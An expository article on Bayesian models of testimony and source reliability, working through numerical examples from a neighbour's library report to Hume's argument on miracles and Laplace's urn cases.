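# Bayesian models of testimony and of inference about speakers

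## What a report is evidence for

In philosophy, testimony means learning things because someone said them. Most people learn about history, science and politics this way, and also when and where they were born. Bayesian models of testimony use probability theory to work out how strongly a listener should believe a claim after hearing someone make it. Related models from cognitive science use the same mathematics to work out what the speaker meant. Both begin by distinguishing "X" from "S said X", a difference people tend to overlook in ordinary talk.

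Suppose it is a public holiday and your neighbour tells you that the library is open. You heard her clearly, so you can be practically certain that she said so, but you can't be as certain that the library is open. She may have relied on last year's hours, confused two branches, or had some reason for wanting you to walk there. Her report (the event that she asserted the thing) is a fact about her, so you have to infer from it whether the library is open, even if you do so too quickly to notice.

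### Updating on a report

Bayesians treat belief as a matter of degree and measure it as a probability from 0 to 1. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Hartmann and Sprenger, 2010) explains one way to give these numbers a meaning, which is through betting. If you think it fair to risk 3 euros to win 7 on a bet that the library is open, your degree of belief that it is open is 3/(3 + 7), or 0.3. The usual argument for following the rules of probability is that if your degrees of belief break them, you can be offered a "Dutch book", a set of bets that each look fair to you but together lose you money whatever happens.

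The rule for learning from a report is Bayes' rule, and its handiest form uses odds. The odds on a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. Write X for the claim and R for the report. Then:

P(X given R) / P(not-X given R) = P(X) / P(not-X) × P(R given X) / P(R given not-X)

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after the report. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the odds before the report. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false.

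If the library opens on three public holidays in ten, the prior probability that it is open on a given holiday is 0.3, and the prior odds are 3 to 7. If your neighbour is four times as likely to tell you it is open when it is as when it isn't, her report multiplies those odds by four, giving 12 to 7, which is a probability of 12/19, or about 0.63. Counting cases gives the same answer. If she says "open" on 80% of open days and 20% of closed days, then over 100 holidays she says it on 24 of the 30 open days and 14 of the 70 closed days. The library is therefore open on 24 of the 38 days when she says it is, or about 63%. Rates of 40% and 10% would give the same probability, because only their ratio matters. If she were equally likely to say "open" either way, the ratio would be one and her report would not change the probability.

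A fairly good informant has therefore raised a doubtful claim to somewhat better than even, which may feel low. People easily neglect the prior in these calculations, as a published error shows. In Hartmann and Sprenger's example, a friend has bought a new car, and the prior probability that it is a Ford is 0.1. He then turns up driving a Ford, which has a probability of 0.8 if he owns one and 0.05 if he doesn't. Hartmann and Sprenger give the posterior as roughly 0.94, but their figures yield 0.64: the likelihood ratio is 16 and the prior odds are 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 16 to 9. With the same likelihood ratio, a prior of one half would give 0.94.

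They use the same car example to distinguish the strength of evidence from how much it changes a particular person's mind. If you already knew that your friend firmly planned to buy a Ford, and so had a prior of 0.95, seeing him in one would hardly change your belief, but the likelihood ratio would still be 16. The distinction matters for testimony because a listener may barely change their mind after a report and still consider the witness reliable.

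### A model of the source

Where does a number like four come from? Usually from a story about how the report came about. Modellers call such a story a generative model, since it lays out, step by step, how the thing observed might have arisen. For a speaker there are four parts: the state of the world, what she knows of it, what she wants, and what she says. With w, k, g and u for these in order, a simple version is:

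P(w, k, g, u) = P(w) × P(k given w) × P(g) × P(u given k and g)

A speaker's words depend on her knowledge and her goals, and her knowledge depends on the world. The listener observes only the words, and has to work out which combinations of world, knowledge and goals would have made them likely. The quantities he infers but never observes are called latent variables.

In one story about the neighbour, she is honest but often uninformed. On 60% of holidays she has walked past the library and says what she saw. On the rest she guesses, saying "open" half the time. She is therefore 80% likely to say "open" when the library is open and 20% likely when it is shut, a ratio of four. In a second story she always knows, but on one holiday in four she has an overdue book she hopes you will return for her, and she says "open" regardless. She is then certain to say "open" when the library is open and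 25% likely when it is shut, which is also a ratio of four.

After hearing "open", you should put the probability that the library is open at 0.63 in both cases, but "shut" should change your belief by different amounts. The guesser's "shut" raises the probability that the library is shut from 0.7 to about 0.9. The neighbour who may have an overdue book says "shut" only when it is true, so after hearing it from her you can be certain. A single score for trustworthiness would miss this difference, which is the main reason to model what a source knows separately from what she wants. You can also use the backward inference to learn about the neighbour. The chance that she has a book to return rises from 0.25 to about 0.53 after she says "open", because she would say that if she had one.

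### Witnesses and conversations

Two research traditions build models of this kind, and for the most part they have worked on different halves of the problem.

Formal epistemologists, who study knowledge and belief with mathematical tools, have worked out models of what a listener should believe after one report, or after several that agree, and of how the witness's record should affect that belief. A standard reference is the 2003 book by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, whose best-known model treats the witness's reliability (how closely her reports follow the truth) as one more unknown. In this work the content of the report is rarely in doubt, and the listener only has to judge whether it is true.

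Cognitive scientists study why a speaker chose particular words. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's view of talk as a kind of rational, cooperative action. Davies (2000) illustrates this view with an exchange in which one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and the other replies that she is going to the supermarket in five minutes. Taken literally, the reply has nothing to do with milk, but any competent speaker of English gathers that there is none left and that she will buy some.

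Grice explained this by proposing that people in a conversation contribute what its purpose requires at each stage. He called this the cooperative principle and placed four groups of maxims under it.

- **Quality:** say nothing you believe to be false, and nothing for which you lack adequate evidence.
- **Quantity:** give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
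- **Manner:** avoid obscurity and ambiguity, and be brief.

In the milk case, the hearer assumes that the reply is relevant. The speaker's trip to the supermarket bears on the question only if she means to buy milk there, and if there were a pint in the fridge, "yes" would have been shorter and more informative. The hearer therefore concludes that there is no pint. Grice called a conclusion like this, which goes beyond the literal content of the words, an implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradicting herself by adding that there is a pint behind the orange juice.

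Grice's maxims can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes a speaker who must either say less than the other person wants to know or say something she doesn't have enough evidence for. An honest speaker in that position will be vague, and her listener can learn something from that. If your neighbour says that the library is "usually open on holidays", you can guess that she hasn't been past it today. The maxim of quality covers the two most obvious ways a witness goes wrong, lying and speaking without grounds. In the generative model, lying depends on the speaker's goals, and speaking without grounds depends on her knowledge.

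Grice's maxims are hard to test against data. Goodman and Frank point out in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (2016) that researchers found the maxims hard to formalize, and that the maxims predict only the direction of an effect, although people's judgments in experiments come in degrees. Their rational speech act (RSA) model replaces the maxims with a single quantity, the speaker's utility, which measures how well an utterance serves her aims. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer what the speaker meant by the utterance.

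The basic RSA model leaves out most of what worries epistemologists about testimony. It assumes that the speaker knows the facts and wants to help, and its chain of reasoning ends with an imagined listener who takes every sentence to be true. Goodman and Frank acknowledge that this is an idealization. They present the model as an account of what listeners assume about speakers, assumptions they call "perhaps optimistic", and not of how rational speakers really are. The witness models make the opposite simplification, allowing that a speaker may be unreliable but treating the meaning of each sentence as clear. The mathematics requires neither restriction, and extended RSA models include speakers who are uncertain or who have aims other than informing.

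### Whether trust has to be earned

All of these models need a starting value for how reliable a source is, and philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about where it should come from. In *Of Miracles*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), David Hume held that it comes from experience alone. He thought we believe witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts, and that no one could know of a connection between testimony and reality in advance. On his view, we would have no reason to trust people if we had not learned that they mostly remember tolerably well, incline towards the truth and feel shame when caught lying. Experience also gives us grounds for discounting a witness, among which Hume lists contradiction among witnesses, doubtful character, an interest in the outcome, and a manner either too hesitant or too vehement.

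Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, a collection that includes his *Inquiry into the Human Mind* of 1764, rejected Hume's view that trust in testimony grows out of experience. He argued that nature gives people two matching dispositions, a principle of veracity, which makes speaking the truth easy and natural, and a principle of credulity, which makes hearers believe what others tell them. Without credulity, a person's word would carry no more authority than his dreams until we had positive proof of his honesty, and children, who have no such proof, could never learn from anyone. Reid also reasoned that if Hume were right, trust should be weakest in small children and strengthen with age. Instead, he said, trust begins without limit and experience then restrains it.

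That is a good argument about how trust develops, but less clearly one about when trust is justified, since a child might be built to believe too much. The modern debate is mostly about justification. Reductionists, following Hume, say that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest on testimony. Anti-reductionists, following Reid, say that a hearer may believe what she hears unless she has some reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the difference with two people who tell you that your team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a reliable sports reporter, and the other is a stranger you know nothing about. Believing the friend is plainly justified, but it is harder to say whether believing the stranger is.

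In a Bayesian model, the dispute is about the prior on reliability. Suppose a source answers yes-or-no questions and is right equally often whichever answer is true. A listener's prior then works like a stock of true and false reports he already has in mind, to which he adds each report he checks. A strict follower of Hume might start with one of each. He expects her to be right half the time, so the likelihood ratio of her first report is one and the probability of the library stays at 0.3. A follower of Reid might start with a hundred true and one false, based on Reid's remark that even the greatest liars speak truth a hundred times for each lie. (Reid was making a rhetorical point and had measured nothing.) This listener gives the first report a likelihood ratio of 100, which raises the probability of the library to about 0.98. The follower of Hume would need to check 99 of her reports,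 and find them all true, to reach the prior that the follower of Reid started with.

Both listeners follow the rules of probability theory, which govern how degrees of belief relate to each other and how they change, so the theory doesn't determine which listener is right.

In practice the two may be closer than this. An adult who meets a stranger has a lifetime of experience with other strangers, so even a reductionist can start well above one half. Anti-reductionists reply, in what is probably their best argument, that this experience may itself depend on testimony. To know that Alice told the truth I may have relied on Bill, and to know that Bill is dependable I may have relied on Carly, and eventually I run out of people or come back to Alice. Few of us have personally checked much of what we hear about medicine or history. Local reductionists answer by asking only for reasons to trust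 this speaker on this subject. That fits the fact that a friend can be an excellent source on her own taste in music and a poor one on politics, and a careful model would give her a separate reliability for each. It is less help in explaining why a traveller who asks a passer-by the way to her hotel seems entitled to follow the directions.

A standing objection to anti-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. In a case from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, visitors from another planet drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which apparently records that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no reason to doubt it, but you also don't know what these creatures know or want, or whether the marks are a diary, a joke or a spelling exercise. In the terms used above, you have no generative model of the source, so you have no basis for assigning a likelihood ratio.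 It is hard to see what could justify trusting the notebook by default, since Reid based his default on human nature, which the visitors don't share.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two compromises. In the first, adults need positive reasons to accept testimony but young children do not. In the second, which is Lackey's, the hearer needs only modest reasons so long as the speaker is in fact reliable. The second is awkward for a Bayesian because the listener can't condition on the speaker's actual reliability.

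Some philosophers take the more radical position that testimony doesn't work as evidence at all. On the assurance view, which the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry sets out, a friend who tells you that the ice cream shop is open gives you her guarantee, and that guarantee justifies your belief. A guarantee has to be given deliberately, unlike a fingerprint, which is evidence even if nobody meant to leave it. Critics imagine an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who knows your friend as well as you do and is just as good a judge of what people say, but who has been given no guarantee. It is hard to see how her belief that the shop is open is any less well supported than yours. A Bayesian model gives you both the same likelihood ratio, because your friend spoke the same words for the same reasons, whoever was listening.

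## One witness whose reliability is unknown

In the library example, we knew how often the neighbour had looked and how often she guessed. Listeners rarely know that much about a source. When a report surprises them, they have to reconsider both the claim and the person who made it. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) gives the example of Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and then sees a distant acquaintance endorse the claim that they do. It seems reasonable for Anna to trust the acquaintance a little less and, if she had thought him highly reliable, to become less sure of her own view as well. The two best-known models that make both changes at once come from Bovens and Hartmann's 2003 book and from a 2011 publication by the philosopher Erik Olsson.

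### A source that either knows or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann model a source who says "yes" or "no" to a hypothesis H with prior probability h. With probability r the source is reliable, meaning that she always says "yes" if H is true and "no" if it is false. Otherwise she is a randomizing source, who says "yes" with probability a whether or not H is true. The model also assumes that her reliability is independent of whether H is true. This is usually safe, but Merdes and colleagues point out an exception. If H is the hypothesis that people suffer from confirmation bias, its truth would make the people reporting on it less reliable.

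A listener can hear "yes" in three ways:

- H is true and the source is reliable, with probability hr.
- H is true and the source is randomizing, with probability h(1−r)a.
- H is false and the source is randomizing, with probability (1−h)(1−r)a.

These add up to hr + (1−r)a, the total probability of a "yes". The posterior probability of H is the share of that total in which H is true, and the posterior probability that the source is reliable is the share in which she is:

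P(H given "yes") = h(r + (1−r)a) / (hr + (1−r)a)

P(reliable given "yes") = hr / (hr + (1−r)a)

The neighbour who has either walked past the library or guessed fits this model, with h = 0.3, r = 0.6 and a = 0.5. The three probabilities are then 0.18, 0.06 and 0.14, which total 0.38. After she says "open", the probability that the library is open rises from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, as before. The probability that she has looked falls from 0.6 to 0.18/0.38, or about 0.47.

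A neighbour who always looked would say "open" on 30% of holidays, because the library is open on 30% of them, while a guesser would say it on 50%. Hearing "open" therefore makes it more likely that she guessed. If a reliable source says "yes" with probability h and a randomizing source says it with probability a, the likelihood ratio for reliability after a "yes" is h/a, so trust rises only when h is greater than a. After a "no", trust rises only when h is less than a. If the neighbour says "shut", for example, the probability that she has looked rises from 0.6 to about 0.68. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch found experimental support for this account of how people revise their trust.

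The value of a matters more than it might seem to. Suppose the neighbour says "open", and the priors stay at 0.3 for the library and 0.6 for her having looked:

| Chance that a guesser says "open" (a) | Probability that the library is open | Probability that she has looked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.33 |

If people who haven't looked nearly always say "shut", then "open" is good evidence on both counts.

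Merdes and colleagues defend the model as a minimal picture of a source about whom the listener knows almost nothing. They say that Bovens and Hartmann never meant it to explain how people come to say things, and indeed nobody answers questions by tossing a coin. The model also covers more cases than the word "random" suggests. It fits the neighbour with the overdue book, with r = 0.75 and a = 1, because on the days when she wants the book returned, what she says doesn't depend on the truth.

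### Sources that are wrong more often than right

The model does not allow for anti-reliable sources, such as a consistent liar or a thermometer whose maker swapped the labels "hot" and "cold". Such a source is informative once you know to reverse its reports. *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology* (Olsson 2011) presents a model that does allow for them. It is part of Laputa, a computer program that simulates people who investigate a question and tell each other what they think.

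In Olsson's model the source is correct with some probability x, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and is the same whether the claim is true or false. At x = 1 she is always right, at 0.5 she is randomizing, and at 0 she is always wrong. The listener doesn't know x, so he spreads his belief over the possible values with a density τ(x), whose mean is M. When she says "yes", he updates both his belief in the claim and this density:

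h′ = Mh / (Mh + (1−M)(1−h))

τ′(x) = τ(x) × (xh + (1−x)(1−h)) / (Mh + (1−M)(1−h))

The equation for h′ is Bayes' rule with a likelihood ratio of M/(1−M), so for a single report h′ depends on the density only through its mean. The equation for τ′ gives more weight to values of x that made the report more probable. A "yes" therefore shifts weight toward high values of x if the claim was probably true before the report, and toward low values if it was probably false.

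This example uses the stock of true and false reports from the previous section, which statisticians call a beta distribution. Suppose the listener starts with four true reports and one false. Then M is 0.8, the likelihood ratio is four, and "open" again raises the probability of the library from 0.3 to 0.63. He can't check the report, so in effect he adds 0.63 of a true report and 0.37 of a false one to his stock. The mean falls to 4.63/6, or about 0.77.

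Merdes and colleagues call this expectation-based updating, because the listener judges the source by how well her report fits what he already expects. They contrast it with outcome-based updating, in which he compares past reports with what turned out to be true. Pregnancy tests can be judged by outcomes, because it eventually becomes clear who was pregnant. *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence* (Vallinder and Olsson 2014) shows that in Olsson's model a report raises the listener's trust in its source if he already thought its content was probably true, and lowers it if he thought the content was probably false.

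Once M drops below one half, the likelihood ratio drops below one, and the source's reports are evidence against what she says. In a sample run that Olsson prints, Sherlock Holmes hears his brother Mycroft deny a claim. Sherlock's mean trust in Mycroft is only 0.189, so the denial raises his belief in the claim from 0.52 to 0.82. The claim is true, so Sherlock's distrust makes his belief more accurate. But Mycroft's mean trust in his own investigations is only 0.396, so when one of them correctly supports the claim, his belief in it falls from 0.19 to 0.13.

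A listener can end up in Mycroft's position even if he doesn't distrust the source at first. Suppose he gives a true claim a probability of 0.1 and starts with a count of two true reports and one false, so that M is about 0.67. An honest and well-informed source then tells him three times that the claim is true, checking afresh each time. If he applies Olsson's equations after each report, the first two raise his belief from 0.10 to 0.18 and then to 0.21. But he thought each report unlikely, so his trust falls, and M is 0.47 after two reports. The third true report therefore lowers his belief to 0.19.

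Vallinder and Olsson call this a "spiral of distrust". Merdes and colleagues find it troubling that a listener's priors can determine whether a report is evidence for a claim or against it. Treating a report as evidence against its claim can be reasonable, since you should disbelieve someone you have repeatedly caught lying. But the listener in the example hasn't caught the source lying and only disagreed with the source to begin with.

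### Several reports from one source

A mistake means something different in Bovens and Hartmann's model than in Olsson's. Merdes and colleagues explain the difference with urns of coloured balls. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, one urn holds only red balls and the other only blue. A reliable source shows you a ball from the chosen urn, so you know which urn it was, and an unreliable source shows you a ball from somewhere else. In Olsson's model, each urn holds a mixture in unknown proportions, and someone may have swapped the labels.

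If a source answers the same question "yes", then "no", then "yes", Olsson's listener can suppose that she is right about two-thirds of the time, or about one-third. Bovens and Hartmann's listener knows that a reliable source never errs, so he concludes that she is randomizing and returns to his prior for H.

He reaches that conclusion only if he considers all the reports together. Bovens and Hartmann apply their model this way, and Merdes and colleagues call it global updating. Users of Olsson's model have instead updated locally. After each report, they use the new belief and the new trust as the priors for the next, and treat belief and trust as independent. The table shows the results of each method in Bovens and Hartmann's model when the neighbour sends two messages about the same holiday. If she hasn't looked, she guesses afresh each time. Each cell gives the probability that the library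 is open, followed by the probability that she is reliable.

| Messages, in order | Global updating | Local updating |
|---|---|---|
| "open", "open" | 0.75, 0.64 | 0.83, 0.53 |
| "open", "shut" | 0.30, 0 | 0.38, 0.40 |
| "shut", "open" | 0.30, 0 | 0.36, 0.29 |

Local updating gives too much weight to the second "open" and too little to the contradiction. It also gives different answers depending on which message came first, which is hard to defend when the messages are the same. These problems arise because, after one report, whether the library is open and whether the neighbour is reliable are no longer independent. If the neighbour was reliable when she said "open", the library is certainly open. A listener who remembers only that the library is 63% likely to be open and the neighbour 47% likely to be reliable has lost that connection.

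The same loss explains why the listener turned against an honest source. If he starts with the same priors but considers her three reports together, his belief rises from 0.10 to 0.18, then 0.25, then 0.31. In this case, the error comes from the local shortcut, not from Olsson's assumptions about reliability.

Merdes and colleagues still think local updating is largely unavoidable for real people, because the alternative is to remember every past report and recalculate from the start. That seems too pessimistic, since a listener can keep the joint probabilities instead. After the neighbour says "open", these are 0.47 that she is reliable and the library is open, 0.16 that she is guessing and it is open, and 0.37 that she is guessing and it is shut. Updating these three numbers with each new report gives the global answer whatever order the reports arrive in, so the listener doesn't need to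 store them. There are many probabilities to track only when one source speaks on many questions that all remain unsettled.

They also object that the global method isn't really a way of learning about the source, because the prior for her reliability fixes the result and doesn't "wash out" as reports accumulate. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, the prior does wash out when the reports are consistent. After ten messages of "open", a listener who began with r = 0.1 assigns a probability of 0.98 to the library being open, and one who began with r = 0.6 assigns 0.998.

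Repetition is a separate difficulty, because ten messages of "open" deserve this much weight only if the neighbour has looked, or guessed, ten times. Vallinder and Olsson suggest reading each message in Laputa as a claim to have a new and independent reason. This avoids the problem but doesn't describe a person who only repeats herself.

Another of their simulations involved people who investigate a question alone and are right 60% of the time. When these people trusted their own results at 0.7 instead of the accurate 0.6, their average gain in true belief was 70% larger. For people who are right 80% of the time, trusting themselves at 0.9 added only 9%. Overestimating other people rarely helped. Vallinder and Olsson's explanation is that overconfidence protects a mediocre investigator from losing faith in herself after a run of bad luck, though they call their evidence inconclusive. If they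 are right, some of the benefit probably comes from offsetting an error in local updating.

### Testing the models against a known truth

Local updating might work well enough in practice despite its faults, so Merdes and colleagues tested it by simulation. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow had already studied Olsson's model in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), and the new simulations extended that study to include a local version of Bovens and Hartmann's model. In each run, a simulated listener heard ten reports from one source about one claim. The source's true rate of correct reports and the base rate (how often the claim was true across runs) each varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, giving 441 combinations with 1,000 runs of each.

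The listeners began with a trust of about 0.66. Merdes and colleagues compared them with a "fixed-trust" listener, who kept that figure throughout, and an optimal listener, who knew the source's true accuracy. They scored final beliefs with the Brier score, the squared distance between the belief and the truth. Certainty in the truth scores 0, a belief of one half scores 0.25, and certainty in a falsehood scores 1.

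When every listener started with a belief of 0.5, the two learning models scored nearly the same as each other and as the fixed-trust listener, so learning about the source brought almost no benefit. The similarity between the two learning models is surprising because a trust of 0.66 gives the first report a likelihood ratio of about 4.9 in Bovens and Hartmann's model and about 2 in Olsson's.

Only the optimal listener coped with anti-reliable sources. A listener whose trust is fixed does well with good sources and badly with liars. Suppose he gives each report a likelihood ratio of 0.66/0.34. If eight of ten reports are true, he ends up about 98% sure of the truth. If eight of ten are false, he ends up about 98% sure of the falsehood, with a Brier score of 0.96. Olsson's model can represent a liar, but a listener who starts out mildly trusting takes the liar's consistent falsehoods to be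 true. Starting neutral doesn't help, because at M = 0.5 a report doesn't change his belief in the claim.

Merdes and colleagues then gave the listeners the true base rate as their prior. This helped Olsson's listener estimate the source's accuracy, at least for claims that were nearly always true or nearly always false, and the listener did noticeably better than the others with anti-reliable sources. But large errors remained. With good sources and extreme base rates, it did worse than the fixed-trust listener and worse than it had without the base rate, because it relied so heavily on its expectations that it almost ignored the reports.

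They conclude that neither model solves what they call the bootstrapping problem of how to estimate a source's reliability accurately, and use the estimate to judge her claims, when you have no record of her past successes. This seems right, and in Olsson's model the problem goes deeper than the choice of updating method. A source who is right 90% of the time says "yes" to a true claim as often as a source who is wrong 90% of the time says "yes" to a false one. Every possible series of reports is equally probable in the two cases, so the listener can't tell them apart from any number of reports and must rely on her priors. Bovens and Hartmann's model avoids this tie only by assuming that there are no liars.

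Olsson's own results show that listeners can break the tie if they have evidence besides the source's reports. In Laputa he compared groups whose members say what they believe with groups whose members say the opposite. Average belief in the true answer rose by 0.292, out of a possible 0.5, when members told the truth, and by 0.098 when they lied. Listeners eventually worked out who was lying and treated those reports as evidence for the opposite. They could do this because each of them also investigated the question independently, with an average accuracy of 0.75.

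Listeners without such a check may never agree. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, show that Bayesian listeners can move further apart on the same evidence just because they began with different opinions of its source. In Olsson's model, this can happen after one report. Suppose two people both give a claim a probability of 0.5, but one trusts the source at 0.8 and the other at 0.2. If the source asserts the claim, their probabilities for it become 0.8 and 0.2.

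### Testifying to a claim and passing on evidence

Both models concern a source who asserts what the listener wants to know, but sources often pass on evidence instead. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, separate these two aspects of testimony, and Merdes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doctor. She may tell you that you have a disease, or that your blood test shows a raised level of a marker for it. When she reports the marker, her reliability concerns only whether she has passed on the result faithfully, and you still have to ask how well the marker indicates the disease.

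Bovens and Hartmann's model handles this with one more variable between the hypothesis and the report. If the marker is raised in a proportion e of people with the disease and f of people without it, the likelihood ratio of the doctor's report becomes:

(er + (1−r)a) / (fr + (1−r)a)

If e = 0.9, f = 0.2, r = 0.8 and a = 0.5, the report has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. Even if the doctor were perfectly faithful, the ratio would be only 4.5, the same as for the marker itself. Treating her as testifying directly to the disease, with the same r and a, would give a ratio of 9, but that would be a mistake if the marker is her only evidence. Merdes and colleagues think it is less clear how to extend Olsson's model in this way.

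An older method, Jeffrey conditionalization, leaves out the source. The listener decides how probable the raised marker now is, and uses that probability to weight the average of his beliefs about the disease with and without the marker. This is convenient, but it gives him no way to work out the right weight or learn anything about the doctor.

### Sincerity, objectivity and accuracy

David Schum, a scholar of evidence, divided a witness's credibility into three attributes, which Secular Frontier's *How to Think about Historical Evidence about Anything, Part 1* (2016) lists as veracity, objectivity and observational sensitivity. Veracity is whether the witness believes what she says. Objectivity is whether she based that belief on what she saw or on what she expected or wanted to see. Observational sensitivity is how accurate her senses were under the conditions at the time.

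Schum's *Knowledge, probability, and credibility* (1989) treats assessing credibility as a cascaded inference, one that runs through several uncertain steps, and combines the steps with Bayes' rule. The listener reasons back from what the witness said to what she believed, then to what her senses told her, and then to what happened. Moderate doubts at each step add up quickly. If each step is right 90% of the time, and errors are independent and equally likely in either direction, the report is right about 76% of the time. Its likelihood ratio is about 3, compared with 9 for a single step.

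Modellers often merge the attributes again to keep the work manageable. Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, modelled the trial of a Dutch man convicted of murdering his wife. The evidence included his statement that he had been out walking with her. They gave it a likelihood ratio of 99 if he was credible and 1 if he was not, which is close to Bovens and Hartmann's model with a small allowance for error. They note that credibility has several parts, which they combined for simplicity.

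Suppose he is 60% likely to be credible, and that otherwise he is equally likely to assert or deny the walk. The likelihood ratio of his statement is then about 3.9, far below the 99 for a witness known to be credible. If we doubt him because his memory is poor, 3.9 may be a fair figure. If we doubt him because he stands to gain from the story, then a more apt assumption is that, when not credible, he would tell it whether or not it was true, and the ratio falls to about 2.4.

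## Reports of very improbable events

The library in the earlier examples opens on three public holidays in ten, so a report from one fairly good informant can make it more likely than not that it is open today. People also report events with far smaller priors, such as a dead man coming back to life. Hume's "Of Miracles" is about such reports, and the replies to it contain much of the early mathematics of testimony.

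Hume holds that trust in witnesses and belief in laws of nature both rest on experience. He defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, and because nobody has ever seen such a law fail, experience counts as heavily as it can against any miracle. His maxim is that no testimony can establish a miracle unless "its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish". When someone claims to have seen a dead man restored to life, Hume asks whether it is more probable that this person is lying or mistaken, or that the man really came back. He then rejects whichever would be the greater miracle.

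### Putting the maxim into probabilities

Hume did not use the probability calculus, and philosophers disagree about which two probabilities he meant to compare. Write M for the miracle and t for testimony that it happened. In 1991 the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel proposed this condition, with both probabilities judged before anyone has testified:

P(M) > P(t and not-M)

Testimony must meet this condition to make M more probable than not, but worthless testimony can meet it too. Millican (1993), in *'Hume's Theorem' Concerning Miracles*, imagines a fraud called Psychic Sam, who advertises predictions for many local lotteries, hoping that one will come true. You hold one of the 3,247 tickets sold in a lottery with 9,999 possible numbers, and Sam guesses among all 9,999. Your chance of winning is one in 3,247, while the chance that he wrongly names your ticket is only about one in 9,999.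 The condition therefore holds, but his prediction shouldn't change your belief about whether you will win.

Millican's own version compares the probabilities after the testimony:

P(M given t) > P(not-M given t)

These add up to one, so the condition requires only that M be more probable than not once you have heard the testimony. In *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), the philosopher of science John Earman reads the maxim the same way and concludes that it is close to a tautology.

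Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, defends a reading with more content. In the full wording, Hume requires testimony "of such a kind" that its falsehood would be more miraculous than the event reported. Millican takes this to mean that each kind of testimony has its own error rate, f, whatever it reports. If the prior probability of M is m, then a true report of M has probability m(1−f) and a false one has probability (1−m)f. The true report is more probable only if f is less than m.

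In Millican's example, Fred tests positive for a genetic condition that affects one person in a million. The test is wrong one time in 1,000, whether or not the person has the condition. Among a billion people, the test would give 999 true positives and 999,999 false ones, so Fred has a 1 in 1,002 chance of having the condition. When Millican put a case like this to students and others, they typically put the chance at 99.9%. On this reading, Hume's maxim warns against neglecting the prior probability, and Millican credits Hume with identifying this error more than two centuries before psychologists studied it.

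### Lotteries and white balls

Richard Price, the minister who had Bayes's essay on probability published after Bayes died, replied to Hume in a dissertation of 1767, which Earman reprints. Price pointed out that we constantly believe reports of events that were very improbable beforehand. If a lottery has 50,000 tickets, the order in which they are all drawn has one chance in 50,000 × 49,999 × 49,998 and so on down to 1, yet an ordinary report is enough to tell us what it was. Similarly, if a newspaper is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as the birth of triplets, about six of the reports should be true. But a reader who rejected every report of an event less probable than a mistake by the newspaper would reject all nine.

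Millican gives a more recent case. In April 1967 the BBC announced that Foinavon, a 100-to-1 outsider, had won the Grand National after a pile-up at the 23rd fence. If one such announcement in 20 contained a mistake, a mistake would be far more probable than this horse winning in this way, yet listeners were right to believe the report.

Price's newspaper example works because the newspaper's record consists of reports of uncommon facts. If two-thirds of those reports have turned out to be true, that fraction already reflects the low priors, and Price admitted that his conclusion was "so plainly true as to be trifling". But he also claimed that any event the senses can judge becomes as probable as the honest testimony for it. If a witness's senses mislead him one time in ten, Price thought, his report that someone picked a black ball in the dark has a 0.9 probability of being true, whether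 33, 10 or 1 of the 100 balls were black. Bayes' rule gives 0.82, 0.50 and 0.08 for the three cases.

Laplace (1814), in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, showed why the lottery differs from the heap of balls. A witness who tells the truth nine times in ten watches a single draw from an urn. In the first case the urn holds 1,000 numbers, and he announces number 79. This can happen in two ways:

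- Number 79 came out and he tells the truth, with probability 1/1,000 × 9/10 = 9/10,000.
- Another number came out, he lies, and he happens to choose 79 from the 999 false numbers, with probability 999/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/999 = 1/10,000.

The posterior probability of 79 is therefore 9/10. In the second case the urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and the witness reports that the white one was drawn. A true report again has probability 9/10,000. But a witness who lies about a black ball can only say it was white, so a false report of white has probability 999/1,000 × 1/10 = 999/10,000. The posterior probability that the ball was white is 9/1,008, or less than 1%.

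Both events have a prior of one in 1,000, and the witness is equally truthful in both cases. Only the chance of this particular false report differs. If a fraction s of his lies say what he has just said, the likelihood ratio of his report is 0.9/(0.1 × s), or 9/s. Laplace also considered a witness who has staked money on number 79 and names it in one lie out of nine:

| What the witness announces | Share of lies that say this (s) | Likelihood ratio | Posterior |
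|---|---|---|---|
| Number 79, with no favourite among the false numbers | 1/999 | 8,991 | 0.90 |
| Number 79, on which he has a bet | 1/9 | 81 | 0.075 |
| The one white ball | 1 | 9 | 0.009 |

A tiny prior is therefore no obstacle if a false report of that event would be even less probable. Millican accordingly revised Hume's maxim to say that testimony can make an event M more probable than not only if a false report of M, supposing M did not happen, would be less probable than M itself. The lottery report meets this condition, because a false "79" has a chance of about one in 10,000. The report of the white ball does not, because a false "white" has a chance of one in ten. Psychic Sam's report meets the condition but does not make your win probable, because he would be no more likely to name your ticket if it were going to win. The condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient.

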